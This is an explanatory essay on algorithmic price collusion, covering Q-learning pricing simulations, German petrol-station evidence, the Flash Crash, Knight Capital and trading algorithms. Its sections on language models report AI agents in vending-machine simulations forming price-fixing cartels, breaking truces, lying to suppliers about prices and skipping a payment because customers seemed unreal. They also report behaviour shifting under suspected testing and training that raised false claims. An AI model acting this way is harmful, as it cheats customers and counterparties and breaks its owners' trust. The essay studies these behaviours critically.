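Den Boer and colleagues' main objection is that the programs take too long to learn. They need hundreds of thousands of periods, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a profit of 1 in period 165 is worth only 0.0002 today, and everything a firm earns after that adds less than 0.1% to its total. During the first 165 periods, the programs choose almost every price at random. They earn 0.280 per period, more than the competitive 0.223, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. If the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, starting just above cost, random pricing would earn 0.172.

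The 165-period limit is partly a product of the model. A firm that changed its prices every hour and used γ = 0.95 would value tomorrow's profit at 29% of today's, which is unrealistic. But raising γ doesn't solve the problem, because in the two-price game the share of sessions that ended in collusion fell towards zero as γ approached 1. The time required is also a problem. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, notes that Amazon lets sellers update a price at most 30 times an hour, so 850,000 periods would take more than three years. Few shops would accept mostly random prices for much of that time.

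The two-price game also shows why learning is slow. The most successful collusive strategy in this game is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. After one firm undercuts the other, the prices differ, so both charge the low price in the next period. Their prices then match, so both return to the high price. The undercutter gains 0.030 in the first period and loses 0.115 in the next, which makes undercutting unprofitable for any γ above 0.27.

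This works only if the rival responds predictably. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at γ = 0.95, win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable only once fewer than about 29% of choices are random. Even then, both programs must happen to try the high price together several times before they learn its value. In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs settled on this strategy and 2.4% on grim trigger. About 53% settled on strategies that were not best replies to each other, though many of those pairs still charged high prices.

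Their other objection is that both firms must run the same algorithm, with the same settings and range of prices, from the same moment. A firm has good reason to choose something else. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a well-known method that favours prices that have earned more in the past and ignores what the rival charged. With γ = 0.9999, the discounted profit gains were:

| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
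|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Exp3 | 37% | 62% |
| Firm uses Q-learning | 26% | 49% |

Choosing software is like choosing a price, because Exp3 earns a firm more whatever its rival uses, but both firms would be better off if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. All the gains are positive mainly because of the high range of prices. Carissimo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about settings. If each firm tunes its algorithm to maximise its own profit, prices end up close to competitive levels, and they stay high only if the firms choose their settings jointly.

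The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that so much coordination suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. That is convincing for two firms that write their own software, but less so if both buy it from the same supplier, which might give them the same program and similar settings without the firms communicating. *Learning to Charge More* cites work by the economist Joseph Harrington showing that the most profitable design for such a supplier also raises the industry's profits and leaves consumers worse off.

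Firms could also train the software in a simulation before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs that hadn't trained together. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level and stayed there. So a program can't transfer the coordination it learned with one program to another, although it may learn to coordinate with the new one faster. Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm can't learn its real customers' preferences in a simulation.

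They think algorithmic collusion is possible, but that somebody would have to design the software to do it. They expect that a programmer could build software that tries to cooperate, competes if the rival exploits it, and works out which of the two is appropriate.

### Faster programs, changing costs and human rivals

Q-learning is slow because each experience changes only one entry in the table, so a program that tries a price of 1.70 learns nothing about 1.74. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table with neural networks, which adjust their estimates for similar prices together. These programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. That is almost six years of hourly price changes, but only about ten weeks at Amazon's maximum rate.

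The gains were smaller and less reliable, though, ranging from 10% to 60% with an average of about 30%. A forced undercut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. Frick interprets these cases as learned punishment, but the figure was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. The percentage alone is therefore weak evidence of how often the programs learned to punish. When an undercut was profitable, the gain was usually very small, so a firm might not bother to look for one.

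Frick also mentions a different method that reached gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what its rival did. This is very profitable against a copy of itself, but any competitor that undercut it would take its customers. Pairs of different programs often fail to cooperate for this kind of reason. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test in which a neural-network program exploited a slower Q-learner. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language model signalled for higher prices, but its Q-learning rival didn't respond.

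Uncertainty about costs seems to be less of an obstacle. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero (2021) let two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices while their costs varied at random. The programs still earned profits above the competitive level, although one might expect changing costs to make it hard to tell an undercut from an ordinary price reduction.

People also collude tacitly, so the fair comparison is between software and human managers. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put both in the same simple market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. If two sellers both charge 4, each earns 120 per round. If one of them drops to 3, it takes all the customers and earns 180. If both charge the competitive price of 1, each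 earns 30. The human games had a 95% chance of continuing after each round, to match the software's discount factor (γ) of 0.95.

With two sellers, two programs kept prices higher than two people did, while one program and one person produced prices similar to those of two people. With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human one. When most of the sellers were programs, however, prices could rise above the all-human level, especially if the people were inexperienced. The most successful programs had learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

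Werner's programs had finished learning before they competed with people, and they had only six prices to explore, which is far easier than exploring the range open to a real shop. The experiment shows that trained software can be better than people at tacit collusion, but it doesn't show that firms could train the software in a real market. It also suggests that the software may affect prices only when nearly every firm in a market has adopted it.

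Researchers disagree about how common self-learning pricing software is. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in pricing. Werner cites reports that Alibaba and a large Chinese hotel group have used related methods, and a survey in which the suppliers of 27% of pricing tools for online sellers claimed that their tools learn by themselves. Suppliers have a reason to make that claim, because it helps them sell their tools. Many other tools follow fixed rules.

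### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu compared profit margins before and after stations adopted the software. They had no list of adopters, so they looked for stations that abruptly changed how they set prices, for instance by adjusting them more often or responding to rivals faster.

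When only one of several competing stations adopted the software, its margins didn't change significantly compared with those of stations that had not adopted it. When all the nearby competitors adopted it, their average margins rose by almost a third, according to Frick's summary. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor.

This last comparison is the most informative because software that worked mainly by predicting demand better should have helped a station with no competitors at least as much as any other. The pattern suggests instead that the software weakened competition, and it resembles Werner's result for two sellers. The researchers could still have mistaken other stations for adopters. For example, a new manager might have changed prices more often and also wanted higher margins. But that should have raised margins at lone adopters too, so it can't easily explain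 the whole pattern. Something that affected all the stations in an area at once would be harder to rule out.

The timing doesn't fit the simulations well. Margins rose gradually over about two years, and prices changed about once an hour, which allows roughly 17,500 price changes. Frick's programs needed 50,000 periods, and Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million, which would take 114 years at one change an hour. The stations may have used software that had already learned from past data, as Werner says some petrol-pricing systems do. Or the managers may have done the learning, by watching what happened and adjusting the software's targets. Frick points out that human petrol sellers in an earlier study took a similar length of time to coordinate.

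### High prices without collusion

The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) describe a simpler possibility, in which software raises prices just by following a rule quickly. Suppose one firm changes its price once a week, while its rival's software responds within minutes by setting whatever price earns the rival the most. The slower firm knows that a price cut will win it few customers, because the rival will follow almost at once, and that a price rise will lose it fewer customers than usual, because the rival will raise its own price a little too.

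We can calculate the effect with Calvano and colleagues' demand formula:

| | Slower firm's price | Faster firm's price | Slower firm's profit | Faster firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| One firm faster | 1.64 | 1.55 | 0.237 | 0.295 |

Both prices rise and both firms earn more, although neither threatens the other and the faster one is always trying to win customers. If the faster firm's price had stayed at 1.47, the slower firm would have earned only 0.201 by charging 1.64. The software matters because it commits its owner in advance to a particular response. A manager could promise the same response but might not be available to carry it out.

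This example needs one firm to be faster than the other, so it doesn't explain why German margins rose only where all the competing stations adopted the software. Speed could still have contributed, because when two stations both respond within minutes, a station that cuts its price gets only a few minutes of extra sales before the other matches it. A fixed matching rule is enough to produce this, without any learning. Economists would probably call the result tacit collusion, since each firm keeps its price high because of how the other would react, but it would not show that the software had learned to do so.

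Researchers can't tell from the German data which of these explanations is right, because the software is proprietary and they see only the prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the programs and run them in a simulated copy of the market, a test that isn't possible with human managers.

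## What do language models do when told to make money in a market?

The pricing programs in most of those simulations started with no information about the market and learned only from the profits they earned. A shop can now have a language model set its prices instead, and tell it in ordinary words to make money.

### Two instructions that differ by a few lines

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 to make money in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy set one firm's price for 300 periods. Before each decision, it received its cost per unit, a price above which nobody would buy, up to 100 periods of past results, and the plans it had written last time. The copies could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was software.

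The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the model to explore different strategies. The first repeated that the model should do nothing to "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

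In this version of the market, each firm earns 22.3 per period at competitive prices and 33.75 at monopoly prices. With the second text, firms charged 1.69 on average late in the game and earned 28.6, a profit gain of 55% on the scale used for the Q-learning programs. With the first text, which differed only slightly in wording, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

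The objection that Q-learning takes too long does not apply to these agents, because a language model is trained before it enters the market. At one price change an hour, 300 periods take less than two weeks, or ten hours at Amazon's maximum rate.

Den Boer and colleagues had also objected that both firms would need the same software and settings. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the first text and its rival the second, both still charged supracompetitive prices. The firm with the second text charged less and earned more than its rival, so a firm may have reason to choose the more competitive wording. But GPT-4 set both firms' prices, so the result doesn't show what happens when rivals use different models.

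In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using only the first text. The model charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.2, a profit gain of 43%. Like GPT-4, it kept prices above the competitive level, but it earned less than GPT-4 had with the same instructions.

### Planting a worry about price wars

GPT-4 wrote down its plans before setting each price, and with the first text those plans more often included warnings against starting a price war. The warnings may not have affected the price, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the 42 original games, replaced one copy's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and had it set a price again.

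Across 3,024 such trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Erasing the notes can't explain the increase, because the price fell by 0.038 when the researchers did the same with sentences about undercutting. The plans therefore influence the price. However, 0.039 is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars. Written concerns about price wars are one cause of the high prices, but probably not the main one.

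The worry also seems exaggerated. With the first text, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a firm cut its own by an average of about 1 cent in the next period. If the rival kept its price down, the response would grow to about 2 cents. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 each. A firm that drops to 1.70 earns 35.5 at first, and still earns 34.5 after its rival has come down to 1.78. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment is too mild to make undercutting unprofitable. A few responses could have been much harsher than the average.

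In another test, the model was told that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should in theory make undercutting more attractive. Prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685 instead of 1.689, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often than before. The instruction didn't say how impatient to be, and even quite impatient firms can sustain high prices in this market, which makes the result less surprising.

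### One adviser for both sellers

Fish and colleagues made sure that nobody would use their games to train later models, because that training might have become an indirect channel between the two firms. Real sellers who ask the same AI service for advice may not have that protection.

The two-price game shows how a shared adviser could raise prices. Suppose an AI company trains its model to give whatever pricing advice has earned sellers the most. If two rivals both follow the advice, each earns 0.338 when the advice is to charge 1.93 and 0.223 when it is to charge 1.47, so the training favours the high price. A seller experimenting alone would instead conclude that the low price earns more.

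The adviser doesn't need every seller's custom. Suppose the rival follows the same advice with probability s and otherwise charges 1.47. Advice to charge the high price then earns a seller

0.338s + 0.118(1 − s)

which exceeds 0.223 once s is above about 48%. Neither seller has to know that the other uses the same adviser. But each could still earn more by ignoring the advice and undercutting, so the high price lasts only while sellers trust the adviser more than their own experiments.

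Rivals might also end up using the same instructions. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots already offers pricing assistants written by other users.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run vending machines in a simulation. In the basic version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model works alone for a simulated year, starting with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another, so they could explicitly agree on prices.

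According to the news site Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, Opus 4.8, fixed prices less often. It joined one agreement after considering whether a competitor might report it and deciding that the rules allowed price coordination, then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it refused to collude, it seemed to be avoiding a penalty rather than acting on principle.

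Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to propose price agreements in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one game Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". In other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the difference is fairly weak evidence that Fable 5 is more collusive.

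Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one.

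Breaking a truce is dishonest towards a competitor, but it can help customers. The Ukrainian report *Claude Opus 5 became "ruthless" running a vending machine* (Sizov, 2026) describes an episode in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other models to charge at least $2.15 for drinks they were buying for $1.50. It then immediately charged $2.14 itself, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, which saved customers one cent on the agreed minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

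### Did collusion pay?

Some reports mix up the two versions of the simulation. TechRepublic, for example, presents Opus 5's $11,182 as a result from the competitive version, but that was its average balance when it worked alone. The Japanese site TechFeed puts Opus 5's balance in the July Arena round at about $7,000.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Price agreements in the Arena |
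|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Proposed or joined some in all six games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Proposed at least one, then broke it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | None |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | None |

The first two played against each other and Kimi K3, which finished with about $3,200. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four games that the other three played against one another. All three ended with more money than any model in the July round. The models and their rivals differed between the two sets of games, so the results don't prove that cartels lose money, but they give no sign that a model needed a cartel to do well.

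Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one game it paid $1.35 for a can of soda, then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which rules out ordinary mistakes.

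### What the simulation encourages

Andon Labs told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. No competition authority could fine them, and the simulated management sent the same automatic reply to every complaint and never intervened. Customers in the Arena almost always bought the cheapest drink, which intensified price competition and made an agreement to stop undercutting each other more tempting. A company that wanted honest dealing would presumably give different instructions and act on complaints.

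The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. If it treated the simulation as a game, its price-fixing may be no worse than bluffing at poker. That would excuse it only if a model can reliably tell a test from a real business, and a model running a real shop through emails and spreadsheets sees much the same kind of text. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes raised concerns about possible punishments in the simulation, so it could be more cautious in a test than elsewhere.

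### Training a model to win

The models in these simulations weren't trained on the results of their own games, but El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of such training in *Moloch's Bargain*. They used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each commented on both and picked one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winners and, in one of their two methods, also to predict the audience's comments.

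The table gives the results of that method on new material. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
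| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models also used more populist language and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Across both training methods, results were worse in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. This probably happened because the simulated audience judged the messages without checking them, so an appealing false claim could win and then be used in training.

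The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, is much better evidence. But Llama wrote fewer false posts as its posts became more popular, so success doesn't always require more deception.

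El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, which supports the finding that training made the pitches more persuasive. The result doesn't show that real customers would keep buying from a seller whose products disappointed them.

### Was it the goal or the model?

The instruction and the model both affect whether a language model fixes prices when told to maximise profit. When Fish and colleagues changed a few lines of GPT-4's instructions, prices changed a lot. Andon Labs gave different models the same goal in its Arena, and Opus 5 joined cartels in every game while Opus 5.5 joined none. The models also faced different competitors, which may explain some of that difference.

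Maximising a bank balance is an incomplete goal, like Dantzig's diet without a limit on bouillon cubes. But a human manager told to "do whatever it takes" would usually understand that the law still applied. A language model gets some of this understanding from its training, but a Q-learning program has none. Language models differ in how much they act on it. Fable 5 fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that does more harm.

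GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a model told to make money doesn't have to cheat. Andon Labs says it never lied in the simulation, and its balance of $15,515 was the highest of any model working alone.

An explicit ban on price agreements from the owner might well have stopped some of the vending-machine cartels. It would do less about the high prices in the GPT-4 experiment, where the firms never made an agreement. An owner also can't rely on asking the model whether it will cause collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

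The researchers don't know which part of a model's training makes it avoid price wars. One possibility they raise is published writing about cartels. If so, later models could learn a little more about how to keep prices high from every new court case or research paper on the subject.

### Real businesses

Companies have begun to use language models to set real prices. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research showing that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their mark-ups faster than other firms. That research covers AI pricing in general, not just language models, and firms that were already gaining market power may have been more likely to buy the software.

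Experiments with real shops have been small. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. A single office shop like this cannot test for collusion between neighbouring machines. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven real vending machines by that month, which had taken more than $14,000 from over 500 users.

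A larger trial began on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three of the newest models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The businesses listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranged from funeral programmes to Christmas novelties, so they barely competed with one another, and we can learn little about price-fixing from their results.

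Nobody seems to have compared margins before and after competing sellers adopted language models, as Assad and her colleagues did with pricing software at German petrol stations. Online marketplaces would suit such a study because the operator can see every price change and may know which tool each seller uses.

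## How do trading algorithms disrupt a market while doing what they were told?

Online sellers used software to set prices long before language models could do it. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the first seller set its price to 0.9983 times the second's, to undercut it slightly. The second seller then set its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if a customer ordered one.

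Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268 every day. Neither seller had set an upper limit. The second seller's price rose from $2.2 million on 8 April to $23.7 million on 18 April, which matches ten such steps. On 19 April somebody evidently noticed, and the first seller's price dropped to $106.

The book probably cost nobody anything. Programs in financial markets react to each other much faster, and with billions of dollars.

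### Nine per cent of the last minute

The E-mini is a futures contract, traded in Chicago, whose value is $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Someone who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller gains if the index falls. On 6 May 2010, when share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Journalists later identified the company as Waddell & Reed.

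The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute. The joint report by the staffs of two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, describes it as running "without regard to price or time". Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report at length, and most of this timeline comes from it:

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
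| 2:42 | The steepest fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 2:55 to 3:08 | The E-mini returns to about its earlier price (accounts differ on when) |

The program used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This usually works, since heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another, and some of the volume came from the program's own sales.

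A simplified calculation shows how the loop works. Let X be the number of contracts that other people would trade each minute anyway, and suppose that traders resell each of the program's contracts k times before somebody keeps it. Volume then settles at

volume = X / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

If nobody resells, the program raises volume by only about 10%. If k is 5, both volume and the program's sales more than double. If k is above about 10, volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

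Nobody knows the true k, but there was a lot of reselling. According to the regulators, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds or less, traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after the pause. It sold about two and a half times as fast when prices were near their lowest, because volume was high. Within the previous twelve months, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using methods based on price and time as well as volume.

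By the time of the pause, E-mini buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The trouble had also spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 a minute later, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Some trading firms had left placeholder offers at absurd prices, never expecting anyone to accept them. When the serious offers disappeared, automatic orders from ordinary investors traded at those placeholder prices.

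### Was the program to blame?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the sale was legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. It said the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its claim about sales while prices were rising agrees with the regulators' timeline. The seller's share during the steepest fall may have been low partly because its program worked from the previous minute's volume, so it would have lagged when volume was growing quickly.

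A program that accounts for a small share of trading volume can still sell more than the market can readily absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that the short-term traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total. The program had sold nearly six times that many before the pause. Other traders had to buy the rest, and evidently would do so only at much lower prices.

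Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings as prices fell, although many people had accused these traders of abandoning the market. But their normal behaviour did not help a large seller much. In the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of the purchases made by accepting the best available offer, and for 58% of the last 100 contracts bought that way before the price rose. They were often buying the last cheap contracts ahead of slower traders, and they rarely held anything for long.

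Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate how far a sale of this size should move prices. For small falls, their formula is roughly

fall = 0.0005 × (V / $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ / 2%)^(4/3) × Q / (1% of V)

where V is the value of a normal day's trading, σ is the size of a typical daily price movement and Q is the size of the sale. They adjust V for inflation in the first bracket. The cube root means that selling 1% of a day's volume moves prices ten times as far in a market a thousand times larger, whereas most traders expect big markets to absorb such sales more easily. For 2010, the formula gives

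0.0005 × 18.7 × 0.43 × 1.49 = 0.006

or about 0.6%, but the price fell by 5.12% in five minutes. The size of the sale therefore explains only about an eighth of the fall. The formula ignores how quickly someone sells, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that speed made the temporary drop much larger.

In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues studied the full list of buy and sell orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and find the regulators' account consistent with the data. They also warn that nobody can rerun the day without the program or inspect the other algorithms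 that were trading.

The evidence favours the view that a fast sale that ignored price set off the crash in a market already short of buyers. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Zhou Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld which found that prices for the same shares had stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash. Traders who normally buy where prices are low and sell where they are high had stopped connecting the markets, so the seller was relying on the buyers in one of them. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The program met its target but did not get its owner a good price, which makes this a case of misspecification.

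### When everyone has the same insurance

In October 1987, many sellers following similar rules disrupted the market. Portfolio insurance was meant to limit a fund's losses by selling shares or futures as the market fell and buying them back as it rose. In one simple version, a fund sets a floor for its value and holds shares worth three times whatever it has above the floor. A fund with $100 million and a floor of $80 million therefore holds $60 million in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million, $14 million above the floor. It should now hold only $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million of its remaining $54 million.

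Selling when the price falls works for one fund, because its sales barely affect the price. But when many funds sell, they push the price down further, so they all have to sell again under the rule. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the crash recalls that funds were protecting between $60 billion and $90 billion this way.

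The commission concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse, both directly and indirectly, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Two of the method's leading developers, Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, objected that insured funds had sold only 0.2% of the American stock market's value on 19 October, and asked how sales that small could lower prices by 20%.

Portfolio insurers sold about $13.8 billion of futures and shares over the whole crash, or two-thirds of a normal day's trading. Sales of that size should have lowered prices by 12% to 17% under Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, depending on which earlier months are used to measure normal trading. Prices actually fell 32%, so portfolio insurance may explain up to half of the crash. Kyle had worked for the commission, but he and Obizhaeva fitted the formula to ordinary share trades from 2001 to 2005, not to crashes.

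A clumsy order can do similar damage without any algorithm. Three days after the main crash, an investor whom the press named as George Soros ordered the sale of 2,400 futures contracts at any price down to 200. The previous close was 258, so this limit was too low to protect him. The price fell to 200 within minutes and recovered over the next two hours.

### The eighth server

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of an error in installing new software, not a flaw in the software's objective. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on.

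The old function split a customer's order into small pieces and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop once the order was complete, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the rest of the function. So the eighth server kept sending orders, and it turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. When the losses began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Customers' orders then activated the old function on those servers too.

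Knight needed a second person to check the installation and an automatic limit on how much the firm could buy, and a better objective would not have helped. The sell program of 2010, by contrast, would have passed any installation check.

### Traders that learn to hold back

All these programs followed fixed rules. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) instead simulated traders that learn by Q-learning, the method used in the pricing experiments. Each trader knows what an asset is really worth, but buying it pushes the price up towards that value and reduces the profit on every unit.

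Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than the market expects, there are two informed traders, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. These invented numbers, put into the model's formulas, give:

| | Units bought | Price rise | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $8.00 | $16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | $6.00 | $18 each |
| Only one holds back | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

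Like shops setting prices, two trading algorithms earn more if both hold back, but each has an incentive to trade harder. Collusion harms the market as a whole because the price moves only half of the way to the asset's true value, compared with two-thirds under competition. Investors who rely on the price then have a worse guide to what the asset is worth.

The simulated traders learned to hold back in two ways. The first is by punishing anyone who trades hard. They cannot see each other's orders, but they remember the last price and the last true value. They hold back again if the price moved only moderately, but if it moved a lot, somebody probably traded hard, so they all trade hard for a while. This works only when the traders can infer each other's behaviour from prices. In the example, a trader can tell a rise of $7.50 from one of $6 if other people's random orders move the price by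 a few cents, but not if they move it by $10.

The second way is a shared learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program trades aggressively just as random buyers push the price up, and it takes a large loss. It sharply lowers its estimate of that choice and stops trying it, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. If it has a lucky win instead, it repeats the choice and soon corrects its estimate. Pessimistic errors therefore last longer than optimistic ones. Because aggressive trading has the largest swings in profit, the programs learn to avoid it. The recommender that never shows a viewer chess videos makes the same kind of error, but the trading programs' error increases their owners' profits.

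More random trading weakens the first mechanism but strengthens the second, so noise does not protect a market from collusion. In the simulations, more collusion through either mechanism made prices less informative and the market less able to absorb orders. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not call the second mechanism collusion, because no threat sustains it.

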